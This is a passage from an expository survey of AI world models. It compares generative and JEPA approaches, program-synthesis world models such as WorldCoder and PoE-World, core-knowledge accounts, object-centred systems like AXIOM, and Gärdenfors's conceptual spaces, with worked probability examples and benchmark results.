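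Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, defend generation as the basis of a general world model. They think that the purpose of a world model is to simulate every possibility on which an agent might act, in social and mental life as well as in the physical world. Their example is someone who sees another person crying and imagines several outcomes of offering help: the person may stop crying, or may go on crying but be grateful. They propose a design called PAN, for "physical, agentic and nested", which differs from V-JEPA 2 in most respects:

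| | V-JEPA 2 on a robot | PAN |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | video, then robot movements | every kind of experience, including text |
| Representation | continuous vectors | continuous vectors and discrete symbols |
| Structure | an encoder and a predictor | several levels, with a language model as the backbone |
| Loss | distance between representations | distance from what was really observed |
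| Use | search for an action at each step | simulated experience that trains an agent |

The choice of loss is the most important difference. A model that has to reproduce observations cannot succeed by giving every scene the same representation, so PAN needs no special defence against collapse. It also has to keep any detail that affects the picture, including the crack in the cup if the camera can resolve it. The drawback is that it must account for the grass as well. PAN's discrete symbols help in long simulations, because a small error in a vector can grow from step to step, whereas a symbol such as "broken" is either right or wrong.

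The comparison with Cosmos shows how much computation generation can take when a robot has to search for each action. PAN would avoid some of that computation by training the agent in simulation beforehand, so that it can act without searching. The poor result from Cosmos also doesn't show that generators in general plan badly, because Cosmos is only one generator and the developers of a rival method adapted it for the test. As far as those developers knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before.

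### Whether video models learn physical laws

A generated video can look right because the model has learned how objects move or because the scene resembles clips from its training. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested these two explanations in 2024 by training video generators on simple simulated scenes, such as balls that roll at constant speed, fall or collide. The generators did almost perfectly on new scenes within the range of their training. They failed outside that range, and larger models and more data did not help. For example, when the first frames showed a ball moving more slowly than any in training, the generated ball tended to move at a speed from the training data.

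The errors suggested that the generators copied the most similar training case. In one experiment, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. Colour had the most influence on which training case the model imitated, followed by size, speed and then shape, even though colour has no effect on how a ball rolls. The generators could handle new combinations of familiar objects once they had trained on enough other combinations. The result resembles the experiment on planetary orbits, in which a model made accurate predictions without learning Newton's law. In 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues tested leading commercial generators on films of real physical events and found no relation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they followed physics.

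These experiments used older generators, and a model trained on far more varied video may fail less often. But the generators Kang and colleagues tested did well within their training range and badly outside it, so more data could hide the problem by making truly unfamiliar scenes harder to find.

Developmental psychologists can test what infants expect without requiring them to generate anything. They show infants an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, and measure whether they look at it for longer. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues adapted this test for the original V-JEPA. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and compared its prediction errors. On one set of pairs, the impossible video produced the larger error about 98% of the time. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that accepted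 video, did much worse. V-JEPA had no built-in core knowledge, so predicting video was apparently enough for it to learn something like the expectation that objects persist.

Its advantage was much smaller on harder tests. Meta researchers later made IntPhys 2, a collection with more complex and realistic scenes. The leading models scored close to chance on it, while people almost always answered correctly. Expecting objects not to vanish also helps a robot remember a cup behind a box, but unlike a law of motion, it does not predict where a falling cup will land.

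### Acting first and naming afterwards

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video. That is over sixty times the roughly 16,000 hours that a child who is awake for eleven hours a day has been awake by the age of four, yet V-JEPA 2 still needed a photograph of each stage of the task to move a cup. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) also points out that animals and children choose what to do and learn from the results, whereas developers select the data from which most AI systems learn.

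The request to pass a fragile cup, which opened this account of grounding, is their example. By the time children learn the word "fragile", they have handled and dropped many things, so they attach the word to a model of the world they already have. The developers of many robot systems reverse this order by starting with a language model and adding images and movements, so what the system learned from text provides the framework for everything else.

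Pezzulo and colleagues support this with examples from neuroscience. When a rat explores a room, each "place cell" in its hippocampus is active in a particular spot. "Grid cells" in a neighbouring region are each active at many spots, arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Together they work as a map that the rat updates as it moves. Parts of this system are active before the animal has any experience of navigating, which suggests that movement adjusts an existing structure to fit the surroundings. Cells also fire in sequences that trace possible paths ahead of the animal, much like a rollout.

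The same system seems to represent things other than places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch, and released it at a target pitch. Some of the cells that respond to places in a room also responded to particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular a set of fictional characters were, and then made judgements about them. Brain scans showed activity rising and falling six times as the direction from one character to another turned through a full circle, which is the pattern expected if the brain arranges the characters on a hexagonal grid. If this interpretation is right, people compare popularity using some of the same machinery they use to move around, but the evidence is less direct than in rats because a scan combines the activity of very many cells.

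Their other main example is the affordance, an action that a thing makes possible for a particular animal. An adult can grasp a cup on a high shelf, but a toddler can't. Pezzulo and colleagues describe behaviour as a competition among affordances, in which the brain prepares several possible actions at once and selects one by its predicted results. Actions also create and remove affordances. A monkey that walks out along a branch brings a fruit within reach, and a gazelle loses ways to escape as a lion approaches. A model of affordances need not describe the world in full, and it differs from one body to another. That may help explain why language models match people's ratings less well on bodily action than on other scales.

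The paper's remaining examples concern curiosity, regulating the body's needs, and distinguishing the effects of one's own movements from other events. An animal's needs make some outcomes good or bad for it from the start, while an AI system gets its goals from developers.

Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of this a machine would need. They do not know which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They accept that current methods may never reach a fundamental limit, and that active and passive learning might lead to similar representations of some things, such as space. They concede that neuroscience is not yet precise enough for engineers to use it to decide what to build.

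The claim that the biological route leaves no conceptual gaps is weaker. The examples of uranium and blind people's knowledge of colour suggest that people learn a good deal through language. The order in which children learn is strong evidence about how people acquire their first concepts, but it doesn't show that a system that learns in a different order can't have the same concepts.

### Language models as unusual predictive agents

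Pezzulo and colleagues draw on active inference, the theory that perception and action both reduce the difference between what an organism predicts and what it senses. Someone who reaches for a cup and feels only air can reduce this difference by revising their belief about where the cup is or by moving their hand until it touches the cup. Researchers have built artificial agents based on this theory, including AXIOM, which models the objects in simple video games.

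Pezzulo and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI differs from living things because its knowledge does not come from purposeful interaction. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, replied that language models are the same kind of system as living things, though an atypical one. Both learn by reducing prediction error, but a language model learns from text instead of sensation. It is like a person whose only experience is overhearing conversations, with the speakers and the year changing every few minutes. Such a person would have trouble telling fiction from current events, and Kulveit and colleagues think this explains some of the false statements language models produce.

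Kulveit and colleagues also denied that language models are passive. People follow plans that a chatbot has written and publish its text, so its outputs change the world. In 2023, however, new training happened only about once a year, and information about most of those changes never reached the model. The researchers therefore saw the difference between language models and animals as one of degree, and expected developers to close this feedback loop for commercial reasons.

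Developers have since made much progress towards this by building agents that observe the results of their actions and by using reinforcement learning on software tasks. This supports the view that early systems were passive but language models need not be. It fits active inference less well, because this training rewards success at a task, whereas in active inference prediction error guides both action and perception. The models also gain experience mostly of files and error messages, rather than of physical properties such as the weight of a cup.

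### Attaching language to a model trained on video

A robot that accepts only photographs as goals is inconvenient, because a user who wants a cup moved must first photograph it in its new position. Researchers have tried several ways of adding language. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about videos. It scored 84.0 on one perception test, the best result at the time for a system with about 8 billion parameters. The encoder had learned without any text, so language can evidently be connected to such representations afterwards, as Pezzulo and colleagues say happens in children. However, the language model had already learned from text, so the result shows only that the two kinds of representation can be connected.

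In December 2025, LeCun and others, some of whom later joined AMI Labs, published VL-JEPA, which applies the JEPA idea to vision and language together. According to LeMagIT, the 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the best vision–language models of about 2 billion parameters on visual tasks, while turning its predictions into words about a third as often.

*JEPA-VLA* (2026) starts with a robot model that already turns an instruction and camera images into movements, and adds the output of V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder as another input. *JEPA-WAM* uses an image generator to produce several pictures of what the instruction describes. V-JEPA 2.1's encoder processes these pictures, and the results guide the robot along with the instruction. The pictures do not have to match the robot's real surroundings closely, because the encoder responds more to a scene's content than to its exact appearance.

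Both systems use V-JEPA's encoder without the predictor trained alongside it. They benefit from the representations the encoder learned from video, but they don't use a JEPA to predict the results of actions. If such a robot handles a fragile cup gently, it does so because of the movements it has learned to associate with such words and images, or because of a separate model that predicts the future, not because of V-JEPA's own predictions. *JEPA Dots* (2026) instead proposes a world model designed for robots that follow language.

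### Language models as a limiting case

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper, argues that LeCun's contrast between language models and world models is too sharp. A language model also has states, actions and a transition rule, if the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition rule adds that token to the text:

$$s' = s \cdot a$$

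Every language model fits this description, so on Dubois's account language models are a "degenerate special case" of world models.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that a language model represents anything other than text. The transition rule just adds the chosen token, such as "cup", to the end of the text, so it is the same for every language model and requires no training. The network learns the probabilities with which it chooses tokens, and these belong to the agent, not the environment. Dubois acknowledges that a language model combines the two roles, but a program that chose tokens at random would have the same states, actions and transition rule. The environment that the rule describes is a page of text. To show that a language model also represents a board or a town, Dubois has to rely on evidence from the network's internal vectors, such as the Othello experiments,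 and that evidence would be just as strong without the definition.

The more useful part of the paper describes intermediate steps between a language model and a JEPA. Developers can train a network to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal vector. All three methods can use ordinary text, and early versions have improved performance in programming, mathematics and planning. The last step is a model that predicts the results of actions in an environment, which requires records of what happened before and after each action. Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with ten trillion tokens of text, and calls the difference a data cliff.

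V-JEPA 2 suggests that the cliff is less steep than this, at least for some tasks. Its first training stage uses no actions and its second uses the recorded movements of a real gripper, although Dubois says that it treats each change between frames as an implicit action. The second stage's 62 hours of video contain fewer than 900,000 transitions at four frames a second. That was enough to move cups and boxes because the encoder had already learned from a million hours of video without recorded actions. People who operate robots by remote control generally try not to drop things, so learning what happens when a cup breaks would take a different collection of data.

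## World models built from objects, causes and programs

V-JEPA 2 had to learn from video that scenes contain objects, if it learned this at all. Other researchers build in categories such as objects, causes and agents, and write the world model as a program. For example, one variable holds the material of a cup, and a rule gives the result of dropping it. People used to write these programs by hand, which kept them small. Language models can now write them, which has revived the approach since 2023 but also raises the question of where the concepts in the programs come from.

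### Core knowledge as a starting point

Elizabeth Spelke describes infants' expectations about objects with three principles. An object moves as a connected whole (cohesion), it follows an unbroken path (continuity), and it affects another object only by touching it (contact). An infant who sees a cup slide behind a box expects it to still be there, in one piece. These principles apply equally to cups, rocks and toys, but a child still has to learn that cups hold liquid and that some of them break. Infants also expect agents, but not objects, to pursue goals and to take direct routes to them.

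Infants have these abilities before they learn any language, and Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, take this as evidence that language builds on an existing capacity for thought. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman had already turned the idea into a research programme for AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that a machine needs early expectations about objects and agents, which they called "start-up software", and the ability to build causal models and assemble new concepts from parts. One of their arguments was that people can learn a task from much less experience than a neural network. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games, had trained for about 924 hours on each game, while the professional player who set the human standard had practised for two hours. On Frostbite,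 DQN still reached less than a tenth of the human level.

The right concepts can help a program learn from a single example. In 2015, Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum wrote a program that represents a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, it inferred how someone might have drawn it, then tried to pick out the same character from 20 in another person's handwriting. It chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a conventional image-recognition network. But the researchers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, and the program could do nothing else. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues see the same limitation throughout this tradition, since a model can reason only about the variables its designers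 included.

### Cyc and its hand-written knowledge

Douglas Lenat tried to overcome this narrowness with the Cyc project, which he began in 1984. Over four decades, its staff entered millions of statements of everyday knowledge in a logical language. Given that cups hold liquids, that liquids run out of an upturned container and that people dislike wet clothes, Cyc could conclude that nobody wants a full cup tipped over them, and it could list the steps in its reasoning. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, used Cyc to turn researchers' questions into searches of patient records.

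Critics said Cyc lacked grounding long before anyone said this of chatbots. Cyc is much like Harnad's learner with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because its symbol for a cup connects to its symbols for liquids and containers, but none of these symbols connects to an actual cup. If someone replaced the name "Cup" with "X4071" throughout, Cyc would draw the same conclusions. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith objected in 1991 that meaning depends on how a system uses its symbols in its situation, so adding more statements would not supply it. Explicit, human-like concepts may give a machine much of human conceptual structure, but they do not by themselves make its symbols refer to anything.

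Cyc also depended on people to write its statements and to phrase questions in its logical language. According to Wong and colleagues (2023), programs that translated English into such languages were brittle because researchers either wrote the translation rules by hand or trained the programs on narrow subjects.

### From a sentence to a program

Their own proposal splits the task of understanding a sentence between a language model, which translates the sentence into code, and an inference engine, which works out what follows from it using a probabilistic program that describes the relevant part of the world. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, and Church, a language for writing probabilistic programs.

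Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A strong player pulls with a force of 70 and a weak one with a force of 40, and a player who slacks off pulls half as hard. Josh is known to be strong. Gabe is a newcomer, and the program's prior, its probability before any evidence, is 0.5 that he is strong. Each of them slacks off in a quarter of his matches, and a coin toss settles any tie. A friend then reports that Gabe beat Josh, and the language model translates this as

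```
(condition (won-against '(gabe) '(josh)))
```

The engine runs the program many times. In each run it draws Gabe's strength at random, draws who slacks off, and works out who wins. Gabe wins in about 344 of every 1,000 runs, and the engine discards the others because they contradict the report. Gabe is strong in 250 of the runs that remain, so the posterior, the probability given the evidence, is 0.73. This method is called rejection sampling, and Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

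$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{P(\text{win} \mid \text{strong})\,P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{win})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.344} = 0.73$$

The report also changes what the program implies about Josh. He slacks off in 59% of the remaining runs, compared with 25% before. If the friend adds something about Josh's habits, the same victory becomes better or worse evidence about Gabe:

| How often Josh slacks off | Gabe wins if strong | Gabe wins if weak | Posterior that Gabe is strong |
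|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of matches | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 25% of matches | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 75% of matches | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Beating someone who often slacks off is weak evidence of strength. This follows from how the program determines who wins a match, so nobody had to write a rule for it.

In the full model, strength varies continuously around an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and each player has a laziness between 0 and 1. After reports that Josh had beaten Lio, then Alex, then both together, the engine placed him a little less than one standard deviation above the average and gave Gabe a 24% chance of beating him. Codex translated differently worded reports into the same function. It also had to choose numbers for vague words, so "pretty strong" became a strength above 60 and "real slackers" a laziness above 0.9. The phrase "Even working as a team" suggests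 that Lio and Alex cooperated well, but the translation omitted this.

The method can combine uncertain inferences with strict deductions. Suppose Charlie has two children, Avery and Blake, and a grandchild, Dana. Either Avery or Blake could be Dana's parent. Learning that Blake has two children makes Blake the more likely parent, but then learning that Dana is an only child rules Blake out. Wong and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the method, not to measure its performance. In the tug-of-war example, they also wrote the program themselves, so the language model only had to translate sentences into the program's terms.

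### A program for each new situation

The 2025 system writes the program as well. Wong and colleagues call it a model synthesis architecture. It embodies a hypothesis about people, who on this view do not reason with everything they know, but quickly assemble a small mental model containing whatever seems relevant to the question. The system does this in four steps, using Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

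1. The language model translates the reports and questions into code. The code can call functions that do not exist yet, such as one for whether an athlete has pulled a muscle.
2. The model writes eight descriptions of the background in ordinary English, covering which variables matter and how they depend on one another. It then scores the descriptions and keeps the best.
3. It turns that description into a probabilistic program that defines the missing functions.
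4. An inference engine runs the program and answers the questions by rejection sampling.

The researchers compared the system with people on short accounts of tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Eight questions followed each account, covering three athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and the results of two new matches. People gave five answers to each question so they could show how uncertain they were.

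| Experiment | What the account explained | People | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | how strength and effort (or accuracy) decide a match | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | only which factors matter | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | as in 2, with a new detail that another participant had invented | 20 | 9 |

The invented details included an energy drink and a shoulder injury. They matter because a program written in advance would have no variable for them.

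The baselines were the same Llama model answering without writing a program, either directly or after reasoning step by step in words. The synthesised programs matched people's judgements better overall, and their correlation with people was generally within the range found between two halves of the human group. Their advantage was largest in the third experiment, and larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, which appears in published research that Llama may have trained on. The two approaches did about equally well for biathlon. Wong and colleagues noticed that the language model alone tended to change its judgements too much after a surprising result. If a fast athlete lost once to a slow one, it sometimes reversed its judgement of both, whereas the programs weighed the loss against the other results.

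These results support the hypothesis only in part. The human answers were noisy, and the programs gave smoother and more uncertain answers than people did. The baselines did not include a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through problems at length before answering. Wong and colleagues expect such models to do better on their own, but also to write better programs.

*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model can be trained to match people's judgements about as well as the 2025 system's programs do, without running a program when it answers. The researchers had a language model write nearly 15,000 scenarios about sport, healthcare and everyday matters, with a probabilistic program for each. They ran the programs and trained small language models to reproduce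 the resulting probabilities. On new sports accounts, the $R^2$ with people's average judgements was 0.51 for a language model without this training, 0.77 for the 2025 system's programs, and 0.78 for a language model with the training.

The benefit extended beyond sport. The trained Llama model's average error on a separate test of numerical estimates fell from 29.0 to 23.3, though its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. Training on whole distributions worked better than training on their averages, which suggests that the programs' uncertainty contributed to the benefit. Zhang and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the programs less well than an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters did. This is weak evidence against Gemini, because a language model wrote the programs that supplied the "correct" answers.

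### Learning the rules as code

None of these sports programs had to predict anything that then happened. A system that acts in an environment can test its program against what it observes. Suppose that a language model has proposed this transition model after a porcelain cup broke on a stone floor:

```python
def step(state, action):
    if action == "let go" and state.cup == "held":
        if state.floor == "stone":
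            state.cup = "broken"
        else:
            state.cup = "on the floor"
    return state
```

The robot now drops a plastic cup on the same floor, and the cup bounces. The program had predicted that it would break, so the system sends the program and the failed prediction back to the language model, which might add a condition about the material. The system repeats this until the program reproduces all the recorded transitions. A planner can then try out actions in the program before the robot takes them.

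Two systems from 2024 work in this way. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) combines a language model with a search over possible edits to the program, and keeps the versions that best explain recorded experience. WorldCoder, by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, also collects its own experience. According to *Schema*, it looks for programs that are both accurate and optimistic, meaning that the agent could reach a reward if the program were right. If the program is wrong, acting on it leads to a failed prediction, which gives a reason to revise it. *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts WorldCoder with systems in which the language model predicts each next state. WorldCoder calls the language model only to write the program, so planning afterwards only requires running ordinary code.

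Agreement with past observations is not enough, because a program could store every recorded transition in a table and predict nothing new. Preferring short programs helps. One version of this idea, called minimum description length, chooses the program $m$ that minimises

$$\text{length}(m) + \text{length}(\text{data} \mid m)$$

The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the program's errors on the data. A table has no errors but grows with every observation, while the rule about porcelain stays the same length however many cups break.

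Writing one program for a whole environment gets harder as the environment gets more complicated, since every revision can disturb something that already worked. WorldCoder also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, address both problems by having a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. In an Atari game, one might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that a player on a platform moves left when the user presses left. The system combines their predictions by multiplying them:

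$$p(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o$ is a possible next observation, $p_i(o)$ is the probability that program $i$ assigns to it, and $\theta_i$ is that program's weight. Suppose the player presses left while standing against a wall. The rule about pressing left assigns a probability of 0.9 to moving and 0.1 to staying put, while a rule about walls assigns 0.2 to moving and 0.8 to staying put. If both weights are 1, the combined probability of moving is $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or 0.69. If recorded play shows that walls always stop the player, fitting the weights might raise the wall rule's weight to 3, and the probability of moving then falls to 0.12. A program that does not apply assigns every outcome the same probability, so it does not affect the combined probability. The system deletes programs whose weights become very small.

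Piriyakulkij and colleagues started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each of two games and then let the system play for at most 3,000 steps. They also altered both games by rearranging or adding objects, and gave no new demonstration. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that uses no world model, served as one of the comparisons:

| System | Steps of play | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
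|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | up to 3,000 | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | up to 3,000 | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each move | no training | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21, so PoE-World still lost by about 21 to 9. It learned more from a little play than the other systems did, but PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means collecting a key, which none of the other systems did. The demonstration showed how the game's objects behave but did not include reaching the key. When PPO trained in the learned programs first, it needed 200,000 steps of the real game to beat random play, compared with a million without that training.

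### Board games and later systems

Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the approach to board games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). A language model turned written rules and some recorded games into a program, and a conventional search algorithm used the program to choose moves. On newly invented games, this combination beat the language model choosing moves by itself. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage on noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but found a weakness in how such programs are checked. Lehrach and colleagues accepted a program if it accurately predicted the results of random moves. But a rule that seldom matters in random play can decide games between good players, so a program that gets the rule wrong may pass the check and then lose. In random chess play, for example, a pawn rarely reaches the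 far side of the board, where it can become a queen. The Connect Four variant with very tall columns showed a similar problem with next-token accuracy, and writing the model as code doesn't remove it.

Later systems relax other assumptions. *CASSANDRA* (2026) handles environments that involve chance and uses a language model to suggest which variables cause which. Pinductor, the system in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), writes programs with hidden states, such as the material of a cup that the robot has not touched, and scores each program by how probable it makes the observations. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against all observations so far, simplifies it and plans with it. Rodionov tested the agent on the 25 public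 games and regards the results as preliminary. He also found that earlier versions of his set-up had leaked information to the agent, which is a risk for any agent that can freely run code on the computer that hosts the test.

Most of the effort that code models require goes into writing them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeatedly writing and revising them takes substantial computation, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that each environment needs its own program. A neural network trained on many environments can at least produce a guess about a new one immediately.

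### AXIOM's moving objects

AXIOM learns a model of objects without a language model or any other neural network. It assumes that every scene consists of objects and that each object moves in one of a small number of simple ways, such as falling, moving at a steady speed or standing still. One part of the system assigns each pixel to an object, using colour and position. Another groups the objects into types by their appearance, so that what the system learns about one ball applies to other balls. A third learns a set of simple motions, each of which gives an object's next position and velocity as a linear function of the current ones. A fourth learns when an object switches between motions, for instance when a ball touches a paddle. If an observation doesn't fit any existing object type or motion, AXIOM adds a new one, and it later merges redundant ones.

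These assumptions let a system learn from much less experience. *AXIOM* (2025) reports that its system learned simple games from pixels within 10,000 steps and used limited experience better than competing neural-network systems. One of these was DreamerV3, which learns a latent world model and trains an agent on imagined rollouts. AXIOM's models also had at most about a tenth as many parameters as standard ones.

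VERSES, a company that sells AI software, developed AXIOM, ran the comparison and designed the test, a set of games called Gameworld 10k in which plainly coloured shapes move and collide. These games suit AXIOM, which identifies objects by colour and is built to model simple motions. DreamerV3 has no such assumptions built in, and its designers intended it for a much wider range of tasks and for longer training. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the right assumptions reduce the amount of experience a system needs, but it provides little evidence about performance in scenes with shadows, transparent cups or moving cameras.

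### People and machines on unfamiliar games

A more demanding comparison uses games that neither the person nor the machine has played before. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues reported that EMPA, a program that builds explicit theories of a game, learned 90 simple video games about as quickly as people, while standard deep-learning agents needed far more play. EMPA started with built-in ideas of objects, agents and collisions. It also searched for each game's rules in the description language the researchers had used to write the games, so the correct theory was always among those it could consider. A person faces a wider range of possibilities, even if core knowledge narrows it.

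TheoryCoder replaces this fixed language with Python programs that a language model writes. It also has a layer of abstract actions, such as "open door", so that it can plan with these before working out the individual moves. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) reports that TheoryCoder solved some games that EMPA had struggled with. But people had written the abstract actions by hand, which its developers list as a limitation. A successor, described in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), learns the abstractions too.

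Lance Ying and colleagues argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) that tests should measure how efficiently a player builds a model of an unfamiliar game, and that designers must keep producing games with new underlying structures. Otherwise, a high score could come from training on similar games, as it might on ARC-AGI-3.

AutumnBench tests whether the resulting model is useful for more than winning. People and language models first explore a small grid world with no goal or reward. They then do tasks based on it, such as filling in missing parts of a sequence, planning how to reach a given state, or noticing that a rule has changed. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) found that people recruited online did better than five reasoning models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also tested an agent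 that was given the true program for each world, to measure what accurate next-step prediction can achieve by itself.

The models tested on AutumnBench are more than a year old, and GPT-6 Astra has since outperformed most people on ARC-AGI-3, so the human lead may no longer hold. The benchmark's design is still valuable because noticing a changed rule requires a model of more than the parts that affect winning.

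### Borrowed concepts

An obvious objection to most of these systems is that they don't acquire concepts. The language model that writes the tug-of-war program already has words for strength, effort and laziness, which it learned from text written by people who had the concepts. Passing those words to an inference engine doesn't seem to settle whether the language model's concepts are grounded.

The systems' failures partly support this objection. In the third experiment by Wong and colleagues, the system could not interpret sentences such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers added an example of ordering events in time to its prompt. It recombined the concepts it received but struggled to invent new ones. PoE-World got its objects from a separate detector, which its researchers had to repair by hand for each game. Its programs therefore never had to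 identify a skull from coloured pixels. Montezuma's Revenge is also famous, and a language model may well have learned from written guides that skulls kill the player. The altered versions of the game only partly rule this out, because they keep the same kinds of objects.

However, the names in a program don't affect its inferences. As with Cyc, someone could rename "strength" to "X4071" and "slacks off" to "X4072", and the inference engine would still put the probability for Gabe at 0.73. Any conceptual structure the program has lies in how its variables affect one another. The permutation argument applies to this structure too, since nothing in the code makes it about tug-of-war, and the same program could describe debaters who sometimes fail to prepare.

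A program's connection to a particular rope or cup has to come from how the system obtains and tests the program. The 2025 architecture keeps a program if the language model gives its background description a high score and the code runs, but neither test compares the program with real athletes. WorldCoder and PoE-World keep a program because its predictions agree with what happened in a game. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection theory, there is then a fairly good case that the program's variables refer to features of that game, such as whether a door is locked, even if the idea of a lock came from text. People also borrow many hypotheses from others before testing them.

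Borrowing human concepts is a serious problem for the claim that these systems explain how people come to have concepts, but it is not a defect in a planner, whose predictions are equally useful wherever the concepts came from. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that children start with a capacity for thought and add language to it, but the system they built to illustrate this started with a network that had already learned from an enormous amount of language.

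AXIOM and *Schema* are partial exceptions. AXIOM groups pixels into objects and objects into types without text, although its designers decided that there would be objects and types. The agent in *Schema* uses a language model, but it also writes and revises the code that turns the grid of cells into a state, so it can change what counts as an object when its predictions fail.

### When everyday concepts are wrong

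A different objection is that even if a machine can acquire human concepts, it may be better off without them, because many everyday ideas about the physical world are false. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects, such as a ball leaving a curved tube. Over half of the students showed serious misconceptions, and many drew the ball continuing to curve, although it goes straight once nothing pushes it sideways. In later studies, many people also thought that an object dropped by someone who is walking falls straight down, when it actually keeps moving forward as it falls. If a robot travelling at one metre per second lets go of a cup 80 centimetres above the floor, the cup lands about 40 centimetres ahead of where it was released.

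Some apparent errors may come from uncertainty rather than false beliefs. In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum found that a simulation using roughly correct physics, with random errors in the objects' positions, predicted people's judgements about whether a tower of blocks would fall. Such a model can explain why someone misjudges a tower, but it has more trouble explaining why so many people wrongly predict that a ball's path will bend in the same direction.

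Core knowledge also has exceptions. Magnets and gravity act without contact. A cup that shatters becomes many objects, which violates cohesion, one of Spelke's principles for objects. People use the word "fragile" to warn of this kind of event, yet the principles do not allow it. A system like AXIOM would have to add new objects for the pieces, and nothing in its assumptions would link them to the cup they came from. Core knowledge can still be a good place to start if later learning can override it, as it can in people.

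Programs have an advantage here, because a general-purpose programming language can express Newton's laws as easily as folk physics. Which of the two a system ends up with depends partly on how its developers judge success. Wong and colleagues wanted to reproduce human judgements, so they would consider a program better if it made the same mistakes as people. WorldCoder is designed to predict its environment, so a mistaken rule fails, but only when an observation contradicts it. For example, a language model that learned from people's descriptions might write a program in which dropped cups always fall straight down, and recordings of a robot that never let go of anything while moving would not contradict it.

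## Latent spaces organised around human concepts

A program that lists the material of a cup as a variable is easy to read, but a person or a language model has to write it. Other researchers keep a neural network's latent space and try to organise it around human concepts. Training networks on people's similarity judgements has produced the clearest benefits so far, because it brings vision networks closer to human judgements and usually also makes them better at classifying new images. Forcing a language model's predictions through named concepts makes part of its computation readable, although a concept can carry information that its name doesn't cover. These methods add little contact with the world, since the organisation comes from people's judgements or from text.

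### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

Much of this work goes back to the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who set out the theory of conceptual spaces in a book in 2000. Each axis of a conceptual space is a quality dimension, a respect in which people compare things, such as hue, weight or temperature. A single axis of a network's latent space usually has no meaning that people can recognise. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, as hue, saturation and intensity do for colour. An object is a point in the space. A property such as green is a region in one domain, while a concept such as lime combines regions from several domains, including colour, size and taste.

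Gärdenfors proposes that these regions are convex. If two points $x$ and $y$ lie in a convex region, so does every point on the straight line between them:

$$t\,x + (1-t)\,y \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

If two shades both count as green, every shade between them does too. A learner who knows that green is convex in this sense can generalise from a few examples. Convexity also rules out some artificial categories, such as "lime or orange", because a fruit halfway between a lime and an orange in colour and size is roughly a lemon.

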